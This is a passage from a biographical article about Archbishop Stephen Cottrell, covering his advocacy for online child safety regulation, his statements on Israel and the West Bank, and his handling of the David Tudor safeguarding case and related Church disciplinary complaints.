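By November 2017, when he spoke about *Growing up with the internet*, an earlier report by the committee, Cottrell had decided that self-regulation did not work for internet companies. In Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford says digital world needs children's best interests at heart* (2017), he recalled a Saturday job at a wood-yard when he was about 15. The men left mildly pornographic magazines in the canteen, and he looked at them when nobody was there. He said a boy of that age now had those images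 and much worse on the phone in his pocket. He thought keeping phones away from children was no answer, because a child without one was at a serious disadvantage.

Facebook and other companies described themselves as platforms, with no responsibility for what people did on them. Cottrell replied that a platform could have a ticket inspector. He said the companies already had the technology to check ages and remove upsetting material but would not use it unless pressed, because "commercial interest always outflanks care of the child". He also backed amendments to the data protection bill then before the Lords, proposed by Baroness Kidron, a film director and campaigner for children's rights online. The amendments produced a code of practice for services that children use, one of the most practical results of the campaign he had joined.

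He had less evidence when he warned that too much time on tablets might harm small children's cognitive development. He admitted that the long-term effects were hard to know and asked for more research. In 2019 the government found too little evidence to link screen use with harm, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *Regulating UK Digital Services* (2019).

Cottrell made his best-known speech on the subject in January 2019, in a debate that Kidron led. He had just visited an Essex primary school where all the seven- to 11-year-olds he spoke to used TikTok, which has a minimum age of 13. He said internet companies treated every user as an adult, although a third of users worldwide were children. He wanted designers to make the internet safe from the start, instead of following the usual approach of creating special safe areas for children, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford* (2019)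 records. He argued that the internet was a public space, and for young people "*the* public space", so it should be like a city square or a shopping centre, which people expect to be safe for all ages, with separate places for adults.

He then drew a comparison with fluoride. Adding it to water and toothpaste in the 1970s, he said, had improved everybody's dental health, whereas earlier efforts had only treated the symptoms of decay. "We need to find a way of putting fluoride in the internet," he said. The comparison explains why he cared more about design than about removing bad posts one by one. It is less helpful on the question of choice. Only about one person in ten in England drinks fluoridated water, partly because many people object to treatment they cannot refuse, and most get their fluoride from toothpaste they choose to buy. Cottrell said a common standard would not restrict adults.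 But a website cannot keep children out of an adult area without finding out who is a child, so adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

Lord Ashton, the minister, agreed that safety by design was "absolutely critical". The disagreement that remained was over who should enforce it, and how.

### *Regulating in a digital world*

Two months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications gave its own answer in *Regulating in a digital world* (2019). Cottrell was one of the committee's 13 members, so the report shows what he supported, though not which parts he contributed. The committee found that more than a dozen regulators dealt with some part of the digital world, but none was responsible for all of it or for what users posted. It wanted an agreed set of principles to guide all regulation and a new body, the Digital Authority, to oversee it.

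The first of the ten principles was parity, meaning the same level of protection online as offline. Companies should be accountable for their actions and open to scrutiny, and the internet should remain open to innovation and competition. Services should be designed to protect privacy and serve the interests of users and society. The committee also asked for recognition of childhood, respect for human rights and equality, and education in using the internet safely. Regulation should be democratically accountable, proportionate and based on evidence.

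Few people would reject any of these principles, but they can conflict, as privacy and the protection of children do over age checks. The committee's chairman, Lord Gilbert of Panteg, said in the Lords debate on the report that policymakers had to consider the principles together and balance them, according to Hansard (2019), Parliament's official record. Having to balance them leaves a regulator with a good deal of discretion.

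The main practical proposal was a legal duty of care. European rules, then nearly 20 years old, protected a platform from liability for illegal material unless it knew about it. The committee thought these rules were out of date because platforms now selected what each user saw. But it did not want to make companies liable for every illegal post, since they would protect themselves by removing lawful ones. A duty of care would require a company to assess and manage the risks of its service from the design stage onwards, and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, would enforce it. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had developed the idea for the Carnegie UK Trust. They compared online services with physical places whose owners must keep visitors safe, a legal argument that Cottrell's comparison with a public space put in popular form.

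The committee had evidence that companies removed both too little and too much. Facebook and Instagram together had about 30,000 moderators for some three billion accounts. In 2016 Facebook deleted a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and restored it only after Norway's largest newspaper protested. The committee therefore wanted Ofcom to hear appeals from users whose posts a company had removed, and to fine companies that persistently broke their own rules. It also suggested age labels for websites and apps, like those for films.

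The Digital Authority would coordinate the existing regulators, instruct them to deal with particular problems and look out for new ones. Its board would consist of the regulators' chief executives and independent members. It would answer to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and report every three months to a new joint committee of both Houses of Parliament. Jamie Bartlett of the think tank Demos, a witness to the Lords committee, had warned that it would be easy to pass "very bad laws" based on how the internet worked at the time. The proposal for an authority that kept watching for change was partly a response to this concern.

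In an article for the Church of England's website, Cottrell explained the proposals to churchgoers. He said Jesus kept his harshest words for people who made life difficult for children. He also wrote that internet users had thought they were the customers but had discovered they were the product, because companies made their money from personal data.

### The June 2019 debate

When the Lords debated the report on 12 June, Cottrell said that if a restaurant dressed his salad Niçoise with bleach on a day out, or a hired deckchair gave him splinters, whoever ran the place would be liable. He called this common sense and said it came from a moral tradition of mutual care that ought to apply online.

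The restaurant is not a very close comparison, because a restaurant makes the salad, whereas other users make most of what appears on Facebook. Facebook is more like a park where one visitor attacks another. Cottrell could reply with the point he made in January, that the companies arranged what people saw and so had an editorial voice. That argument justifies holding them responsible for what they promote, but it is harder to extend to everything they carry.

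He also asked, "Why should we have to ask Facebook to take things down?" and thought it would be better if such things never went up. His position went further than the committee's. Gilbert had told the House that Ofcom should concentrate on companies' procedures rather than on particular content. Stopping harmful posts from appearing would mean checking them before publication. Cottrell denied that his approach would curb free speech, saying that true freedom was being free "to do what we must to serve the good of all". Christians have long understood freedom in that way, but the law on free speech has a more modest purpose, which includes protecting people whose speech serves nobody's good.

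His praise for newspaper self-regulation in 2016 did not necessarily contradict this, because Leveson's version depended on an independent body, whereas internet companies wrote their own rules and judged for themselves whether they had kept them.

### What became law

The government replied in writing in May 2019 that the committee's recommendations were "closely aligned" with its own approach, according to Wiggin's *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee's report*. It had already proposed a duty of care in a white paper. It rejected a recommendation that companies publish annual statements about the personal data they collect, and left open the idea of age labels.

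The government's answer on the Digital Authority was vaguer. Ashton told the June debate that ministers were "carefully considering" how new and existing regulators would fit together. When he repeated this, the Labour peer Lord Stevenson said it "did not seem to advance the argument very much", according to Hansard's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019). Ashton worried that setting up a new body would take time when some harms needed urgent attention.

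No government created the authority, and Parliament did not set up the permanent joint committee. In 2020 the competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the financial regulator joined later. The members share expertise and plan work together, but the forum cannot give them orders.

The duty of care became law in the Online Safety Act 2023, as several specific duties instead of a single general one. Ofcom enforces them, as the committee had recommended, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When the committee published its report, Gilbert asked for fines based on global turnover, according to Church Times' *House of Lords report calls for digital controls* (2019). Since July 2025, services have had to protect children from harmful material, and pornography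 sites have had to use effective age checks. A separate 2024 law allowed the competition regulator to impose special rules on the most powerful digital companies, as the committee had also wanted.

The code that came from Kidron's amendments took effect in 2020, and companies had a year to comply. In the June debate Cottrell had feared that ministers would retreat from it under industry pressure. He and several other bishops had written to the Information Commissioner, who was drafting it, citing the parable of the Good Samaritan. Ashton promised that the government would support the Commissioner's office. Services likely to attract children must now give them high privacy settings by default, which is close to what Cottrell meant by fluoride. Kidron and the many people who campaigned with her deserve most of the credit, but Cottrell's speeches made the case in terms that people outside Parliament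 could remember.

Cottrell's record on technology concerns online regulation rather than artificial intelligence, on which other bishops have led. Steven Croft, for example, sat on the Lords committee on AI, and Sarah Mullally opened a debate on AI and human relationships in June 2026 (Church in Parliament, *Archbishop of Canterbury leads debate on impact of AI on human relationships*, 2026).

### Israel and the West Bank

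Cottrell's most disputed public statements have been about Israel. He visited the country and the occupied West Bank from 8 to 11 November 2025 with Hosam Naoum, the Anglican Archbishop in Jerusalem. Cottrell was doing most of the Archbishop of Canterbury's work at the time, so his words carried unusual weight. In Ramallah he began a sermon by apologising for the Church of England's initial response to the bombardment of Gaza, according to Church Times' *'Tell us why you are weeping,' Archbishop of York invites Ramallah congregation* (2025).

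Armed and masked settlers interrupted his visit to the village of Umm al-Khair, in the hills south of Hebron. They left only when police arrived and told them who he was, according to a church association quoted by The National (2025). Women from the Ramallah congregation read him a letter asking him to tell the world what was happening. He had dinner with Anton Goodman of Rabbis for Human Rights, an Israeli group that helps protect Palestinian farmers during the olive harvest.

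A week after he came home, Cottrell said that Israel had committed "genocidal acts" in Gaza and that its treatment of Palestinians in the West Bank amounted to apartheid and ethnic cleansing. He gave his reasons in Church Times' *Archbishop of York describes Israeli action against Palestinians in Gaza* (2025). He said the West Bank was not the same as South Africa, but he did not know what else to call a two-tier system that persistently denied one group its rights. At Umm al-Khair, settlers had split the village and then surrounded Palestinian homes. He called attacks on hospitals, schools and children in Gaza "deliberately indiscriminate", but stopped short of calling the whole campaign a genocide. He said he was criticising a state's policies, not Judaism or Jewish people.

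The next day he repeated the terms to church leaders and aid agencies at Lambeth Palace. In that speech, published as *Justice and Peace in Palestine and Israel* (2025), he also condemned the Hamas attack on Israel as "barbaric and hideous".

Jewish leaders objected on different grounds, as reported in The JC's *Chief Rabbi condemns Archbishop of York for claiming Israel commits genocidal acts*. Ephraim Mirvis, the Chief Rabbi, called the accusation "incendiary and morally inverted" and said that nobody could be honest about the conflict without trying to understand more than one perspective. The Jewish Leadership Council thought the accusation was factually wrong and distorted a war that a terrorist group had started. Charley Baginsky and Josh Levy, who lead Progressive Judaism, acknowledged the suffering of Palestinians but said that such language inflamed tensions in Britain, where antisemitism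 was rising, and shut down dialogue.

International bodies had given some support to Cottrell's terms. In 2024 the International Court of Justice found Israel in breach of the international ban on racial segregation and apartheid, without saying which of the two it meant. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected both findings. But Cottrell's explanation of "genocidal acts" was weak. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and an indiscriminate attack can be a war crime without that intention. He asked what other language he could use, but "war crimes" was available. He was more persuasive about the West Bank, where he could describe what he had seen.

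He also said he would support a motion from the diocese of Carlisle asking the Church's investment bodies to avoid companies directly and persistently involved in severe abuses connected with the occupation. The women in Ramallah had asked the Church to go further and join the wider boycott movement. Cottrell expected the General Synod to debate the motion in 2026 but said he could not put it on the agenda himself.

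He returned to the visit in his Christmas Day sermon at York Minster, saying that "Israeli militias" had intimidated his party and told them they could not visit Palestinian families. He probably meant the settlers at Umm al-Khair. Independent Catholic News' headline, *Anglican Archbishop says he was 'intimidated' by Israeli army in Holy Land*, attributed the intimidation to the army, which he had not mentioned.

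Most of the sermon was about Britain. Cottrell described walking home from a supermarket near Chelmsford, scruffily dressed and late for a carol service. When he tried to ask a couple for a lift, they drove off in terror. He did not really blame them, but he thought people had become afraid of anyone unlike themselves. In Bethlehem he had received an olive-wood nativity scene in which a grey wall stopped the three kings from reaching the stable. He compared it with the walls that people build in their hearts against refugees, homeless people and young people without hope. As with the "Our Father" address, the headlines were about a single remark.

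### Religion in the media

At a March 2026 briefing on the review of the BBC's royal charter, which sets out the broadcaster's purposes and how it is run, Cottrell complained of a "sometimes appalling lack of religious literacy" in much of the BBC's output. Religion Media Centre's *Archbishop of York concerned at place of religion across BBC* reported that he also praised public service broadcasting as a "precious bulwark against polarisation". But he thought religious programmes were becoming the BBC's poor relation, and objected to portrayals of believers as "quaint exotics", according to Church Times' *BBC religious broadcasting poor and underfunded, Archbishop of York says* (2026).

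He widened the argument that June in a speech to the Religion Media Festival in Westminster. According to Averkiou in *Religion is 'central to life' and vital for rebuilding trust in media*, he said people could not understand Britain's history, literature and law, or much of the news from abroad, without understanding faith. He believed better coverage of faith would counter stereotypes, help communities live together and help restore trust in the media. Ten years earlier, he had urged newspapers to earn that trust.

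An archbishop has an obvious interest in more airtime for religion, but that does not weaken the case for informed reporting. In September 2026 the BBC cut the number of Sunday morning religious shows on local radio from 15 to six, according to Peacock (2026) in *Religion news 28 September 2026*.

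## Acting head of the Church of England and the safeguarding crisis

### Welby's resignation and the interim

Justin Welby announced on 12 November 2024 that he would resign as Archbishop of Canterbury, five days after the Church published a review of John Smyth's abuse. Smyth, a barrister, helped run Christian holiday camps for boys from English public schools. From the 1970s he savagely beat boys and young men, first in England and later in southern Africa, and he died in 2018 without being convicted. Keith Makin, who led the review, called the abuse "prolific and abhorrent" and said the Church's response "amounted to a cover-up", according to Christian Today's *CoE reaffirms commitment to safeguarding one year after Makin Report*. Welby had known of the allegations since 2013, and Makin thought Welby could have done more to get the police to investigate. Julie Conalty, the Church's deputy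 lead bishop for safeguarding, thought other senior clergy might also have to resign, according to The Catholic Herald's *More resignations by C of E clergy likely and needed*.

Welby left office on 6 January 2025. The next day, Cottrell took over most of Welby's national duties, such as leading the General Synod and speaking for the Church on public occasions. Sarah Mullally, the Bishop of London, took on duties in the southern province, and Rose Hudson-Wilkin, the Bishop of Dover, looked after the diocese of Canterbury. Newspapers called Cottrell the Church's de facto leader, though he remained Archbishop of York.

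In October 2025 the government announced that Mullally would be the next Archbishop of Canterbury, the first woman to hold the post. The interim ended on 28 January 2026, when her election was confirmed in St Paul's Cathedral. By then she and Cottrell had each ruled on a complaint against the other.

### David Tudor

Within weeks of Welby's announcement, Cottrell faced questions about what he had done at Chelmsford after learning of a priest's past. Sir Stephen Males, the judge who presides over the Church's disciplinary tribunals, later set out the history in the Church of England's *In the Matter of Section 17 of the Clergy Discipline Measure 2003* (2026).

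In the 1980s David Tudor was a vicar in Reigate, Surrey, and a school chaplain. In January 1988 a jury acquitted him of raping a pupil. He admitted having sex with her but said she had turned 16, and Males considered that even on this account Tudor had seriously abused her. A court also convicted him of sexual offences against other girls, but appeal judges overturned those convictions because the charges should not all have been tried together. In 1989 the Church banned him from ministry for five years, after which it let him return. He moved to Canvey Island, in the diocese of Chelmsford, in 1997 and became team rector, the parish's senior priest, in 2000.

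New allegations against Tudor emerged in 2005. The following year the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, judged that he posed a low risk of committing a sexual offence. He kept his post under a safeguarding agreement that barred him from leading school assemblies, serving as a school governor and having unsupervised contact with children in church settings. Males dates the agreement to 2006, and press accounts to 2008. Both may be right, since Cottrell has referred to "various safeguarding agreements". Males thought the need for such restrictions should have been the strongest possible sign that Tudor was unfit to be a parish priest.

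Cottrell learned about Tudor in his first few weeks at Chelmsford in 2010. He has said that he and his senior staff knew the Church should not have let Tudor back, and that they discussed whether they could remove him. Their advisers consistently told them that a bishop could not dismiss a parish priest on the basis of a risk assessment. Cottrell and his staff continued to monitor Tudor, and from at least 2014 the area bishop and the diocesan safeguarding adviser met him every year to review the agreement.

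In 2012 Tudor paid £10,000 to a woman whom the BBC later called Jessica. She said he had abused her in the 1970s, before he was ordained, starting when she was 11. The BBC reported that Cottrell learned of the payment that year, while Males recorded only that Cottrell accepted he had heard of it "at some point". Cottrell's office said that Tudor had not admitted liability and that legal advice was to take no further action.

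Tudor was also an area dean, a parish priest who coordinates the clergy in a group of parishes, usually for five years at a time. Cottrell's predecessor had appointed him in 2008, and Cottrell renewed the appointment in 2013 and 2018. In 2015 Tudor became an honorary canon of Chelmsford Cathedral because the diocese gave the title to all 44 of its area deans. Cottrell considered leaving him out but decided he had no basis for doing so, although he knew people might comment.

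In 2019 police arrested Tudor over a new allegation about his past, and Cottrell suspended him. Tudor was not prosecuted. In October 2024 a church tribunal banned him from ministry for life after he admitted abusing two girls in the 1980s. Another tribunal upheld a further complaint in November 2025, according to the Church of England's *David Tudor review update* (2025). He received a second life ban in February 2026, as Swann reported in *Ex-priest receives second lifetime ban for child sexual abuse* (2026).

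### The calls for Cottrell to resign

Most people first heard of the case from the BBC radio programme *File on 4* in December 2024. Law & Religion UK's *Statement on BBC File on 4 on abuse by David Tudor* (2024) reprints the Church's statement that Tudor's return to ministry "should never have happened". Cottrell said he had inherited a "horrible and intolerable" situation, had no legal grounds to act before 2019, and had suspended Tudor at the first opportunity.

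Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, called on Cottrell to resign, saying that his handling of the case had undermined his credibility to lead the Church. Her diocese is in his province, and she had also called for Welby to go. Jessica thought Cottrell should leave too.

Cottrell's defence was a good one for the parish post, because Tudor had a legal right to stay there unless the disciplinary process removed him. It did not cover the post of area dean, a fixed-term appointment that Cottrell could have let lapse in 2013 and again in 2018. He later argued that the key to managing Tudor was "ensuring he was part of the diocese", but the diocese could have watched a parish priest closely without also giving him a leading role among his colleagues.

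Cottrell's account of 2018 is also hard to follow. He told the investigation that he had no memory of the process leading to either reappointment. But he also said that he had been reluctant in 2018 and had reappointed Tudor, for two years instead of five, because he had heard that nobody else was suitable. Males accepted this explanation without saying how it fitted with the lack of memory. If the explanation is right, Cottrell had doubts at the time, not only in hindsight.

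### The February 2025 Synod

Before the Synod met, another bishop, John Perumbalath of Liverpool, announced his retirement. He did so on 30 January 2025, two days after Channel 4 News broadcast two women's allegations of sexual misconduct against him. One of the women was a bishop. He denied the allegations. His departure added to the pressure on Cottrell because Liverpool is in the northern province and Perumbalath had earlier been an area bishop under him in Chelmsford.

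Cottrell was due to open the Synod on 10 February with a presidential address. Sam Margrave, a lay member from Coventry, tried to stop him by moving to suspend the standing order that provides for the address. Margrave told members that "our national leadership is causing harm" and that Cottrell should at least step back from his duties, according to Church Times' *General Synod digest* (2025). The motion failed by 239 votes to 73, with 43 abstentions, as Anglican Ink reported in *Archbishop Cottrell survives vote of no confidence* (2025).

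Merriman (2025), in *Archbishop of York faces growing calls to resign*, wrote that a third of members had declined to back him. That is correct if abstentions are counted, but only about a fifth of those recorded voted to stop the speech. Some of the 239 who voted to let him speak may also have thought that an archbishop should be heard whether or not he ought to resign. The vote was a poor measure of confidence in him, though having to face it was a serious embarrassment for an archbishop.

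Cottrell began by asking colleagues to lead a litany of penitence and a time of silence, according to the Diocese of Newcastle's *General Synod report*. He admitted he had "made mistakes" and said he was determined to "lead the change we all know we need", as Fox reported in *Archbishop of York admits mistakes as he survives bid* (2025). He asked the Synod for time to lead the Church out of the crisis.

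The next day members debated how independent safeguarding should be. Under the more radical of two models, a new outside body would have employed all the Church's safeguarding staff, including those in dioceses and cathedrals. The other model moved most national staff to an outside body and left local staff where they were. The Synod chose the second and asked for more work on the first, which disappointed many survivors. Supporters of the compromise worried about the legal and practical difficulties of moving staff out of more than 80 dioceses and cathedrals. But the Tudor case shows why it matters who employs safeguarding staff. Cottrell relied on the fact that diocesan safeguarding staff had never questioned Tudor's reappointments, and those staff worked for the diocese he led.

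### Rome and other public work

Cottrell also visited Rome more than once in 2025, the year Leo XIV succeeded Pope Francis. On 23 October he and Leo led a service in the Sistine Chapel, attended by King Charles and Queen Camilla. It was the first public service since the Reformation at which a reigning British monarch had prayed with a pope. The theme was care for creation, and English royal choirs sang with the chapel's own choir.

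The King is Supreme Governor of the Church of England, and an Archbishop of Canterbury would normally have stood beside the Pope. The occasion had added meaning for an Anglo-Catholic like Cottrell because Rome has held since 1896 that Anglican ordinations are invalid. The service did not change that ruling, but Pope Leo treated Cottrell as a fellow church leader in the papal chapel.

Cottrell criticised Reform UK's plan for mass deportations, saying it offered no long-term answer to the reasons people migrate. In November he made his disputed visit to Israel and the West Bank.

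### The complaint about Tudor

The Clergy Discipline Measure, the Church's 2003 law on misconduct, normally sends a complaint against one archbishop to the other. A registrar, a church lawyer, first checks whether the complaint has enough substance. The archbishop can then dismiss it or ask the accused archbishop for an answer. After receiving the answer, the archbishop can take no further action, try conciliation, agree a penalty or order a formal investigation. The President of Tribunals reads the results of any investigation and decides whether a tribunal should hear the case. A complainant can ask the President to review a decision to drop a complaint, but the President can intervene only if the decision was "plainly wrong".

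One of Tudor's victims from the 1980s brought a complaint against Cottrell, and in January 2025 received permission to proceed after the normal one-year limit. As there was no Archbishop of Canterbury, the complaint went to Mullally. Her registrar advised that there was too little evidence of what Cottrell had known in 2010, and she dismissed all of the complaint except the part about the 2018 reappointment. But Cottrell had already said publicly that he had been fully briefed. In May Males ruled that the dismissal was plainly wrong, and in June Mullally asked for a formal investigation.

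Males considered six allegations and decided on 24 December 2025 that Cottrell had no case to answer. He asked whether a tribunal would have a real prospect of finding misconduct if it took the case against Cottrell at its strongest. The Church published the decision on 30 January 2026.

| Allegation | Cottrell's answer | Males's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| He should have suspended or removed Tudor | Advisers said he had no power to remove him | Not misconduct, because he had no power to do either |
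| He failed to protect girls and young women | Church staff monitored Tudor closely | Not misconduct; no evidence that Tudor abused anyone while at Canvey Island |
| He reappointed Tudor as area dean in 2013 and 2018 | A mistake, which gave too little thought to victims | "Mistaken and regrettable", but in good faith and not misconduct |
| He made Tudor an honorary canon | The title went to every area dean | Not misconduct |
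| He called Tudor a "Rolls Royce priest" in 2018 | He did not recall saying so | No reliable evidence of what he said |
| He failed to look into the £10,000 settlement | He thought the Church had already dealt with the matter | He should have been "more curious", but this was not misconduct |

Males's conclusion about the settlement is the least satisfying. He said the payment showed that Tudor's offending was more widespread than the Church had known, and might have cast doubt on the 2006 risk assessment. He thought Cottrell could at least have asked Tudor whether there were other victims, but that Tudor would probably have said no and the matter would have gone no further. But Cottrell could also have sought a new risk assessment, and he was still relying on the 2006 one when he explained the reappointments.

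Cottrell apologised again for the reappointments and said he would take a different approach now. He also said Males had found his decisions were "wholly focused on managing risk", according to Church Times' *President of Tribunals finds no case to answer for Archbishop of York* (2026). This overstated the ruling. Males found that Cottrell had acted in good faith and taken advice, but the canonry was a reward for area deans' unpaid work and had nothing to do with risk. A survivor using the name Debbie told the BBC that the decision reinforced the sense that the Church "protects its hierarchy far more rigorously than it protects vulnerable people".

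The journalist Gavin Drake and the evangelical blogger Ian Paul criticised the decision. In the comments on Thinking Anglicans' *More about the David Tudor safeguarding case*, Peter Collier replied that they had misunderstood the phrase "a case to answer". He correctly explained that an allegation that needs an answer is investigated before it can go to a tribunal. Another commenter, who said he had accompanied a fair number of clergy through disciplinary proceedings, thought that the Church had set a lower threshold for misconduct in their cases. One person's experience cannot prove that, but it helps to explain why an independent judge's ruling did not restore much trust.

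### The complaint against Mullally

While the Tudor complaint was under investigation, Cottrell had to deal with one against Mullally. A man known as Survivor N, who says a priest in the diocese of London abused him, had complained in March 2020 about how she handled his allegations. The registrar wrongly believed Survivor N did not want to proceed, and nobody dealt with the complaint until late 2025. By then Mullally was weeks away from becoming Archbishop of Canterbury.

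Cottrell accepted a new witness statement from N but refused statements from four other people, which he said did not relate to the specifics of the complaint. N asked him to pass the case directly to the President of Tribunals, but Cottrell replied that the law did not allow it. On 7 January 2026 he decided to take no further action, as Church Times reported in *No further action, Archbishop of York decides in Mullally discipline case* (2026).

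N, who had made a separate complaint against Cottrell in December, called it a "blatant conflict of interest" for Cottrell to judge one complaint while being the subject of another "in the very same matter", according to Birrell in *Sarah Mullally cleared over safeguarding breach but Church re-opens investigation into priest*. Andrew Graystone, a campaigner for survivors, pointed out that three weeks later Mullally would have to judge complaints against Cottrell (quoted in *Church drops complaint about new archbishop's handling of abuse case*).

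N asked Males to review two of the five parts of his complaint. One was that Mullally had forwarded a confidential email about the priest to the priest himself. Cottrell had found that the email, sent in N's name by someone else, was not confidential because it also went to 19 other people, including the BBC's religion correspondent. Males agreed. In February 2026 he upheld the whole decision and, though he did not need to, called the complaint "vexatious", as Law & Religion UK's *Complaint against Archbishop of Canterbury dismissed* (2026) explains. N rejected that description and said Males had ignored the first-hand witness evidence and relied on a diocesan memo, according to Birrell's *Church of England dismisses alleged abuse survivor's appeal against Sarah Mullally*. Mullally said she regretted the original delay and its effect on him.

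The review is good evidence that Cottrell reached the right result on the two points Males examined, but he had a conflict of interest whatever he decided. Even a fair dismissal was bound to look bad when the two most senior bishops were judging each other within months. The Church gave N's December complaints against both archbishops to Philip Mounstephen, the Bishop of Winchester. If the law allowed it, giving the 2020 complaint to another bishop as well would have answered N's objection, but not Graystone's wider objection that only bishops judge bishops. The Church has not announced an outcome to N's complaint against Cottrell, and it is not known to have led to any finding against him.

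### Cottrell's position in December 2026

Since January 2026 Cottrell has worked alongside Mullally. In July the two archbishops criticised a South African bishop who had ordained seven deacons in east London outside the Church of England's structures. They called the ordinations "unnecessary" and "ecumenically discourteous", according to Evangelicals Now's *Archbishops call alternative ordinations 'unnecessary'*.

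Cottrell is 68 and has not announced his retirement. He reaches the normal retirement age in August 2028.

Before then, another account of the Tudor case is due. The national safeguarding team and the dioceses of Chelmsford and Southwark commissioned an independent review, which began in March 2025 and will cover Cottrell's actions. It aims to learn from the Church's handling of the case, so the reviewers can criticise decisions that fall short of misconduct. They were supposed to finish in six months, but police asked them to pause when new information emerged. The Church now expects to publish the review in early 2027, according to Law & Religion UK's *Update on Tudor Safeguarding Practice Review* (2026). If the continuing police investigation delays it again, the group overseeing the review will seek permission to publish a summary.
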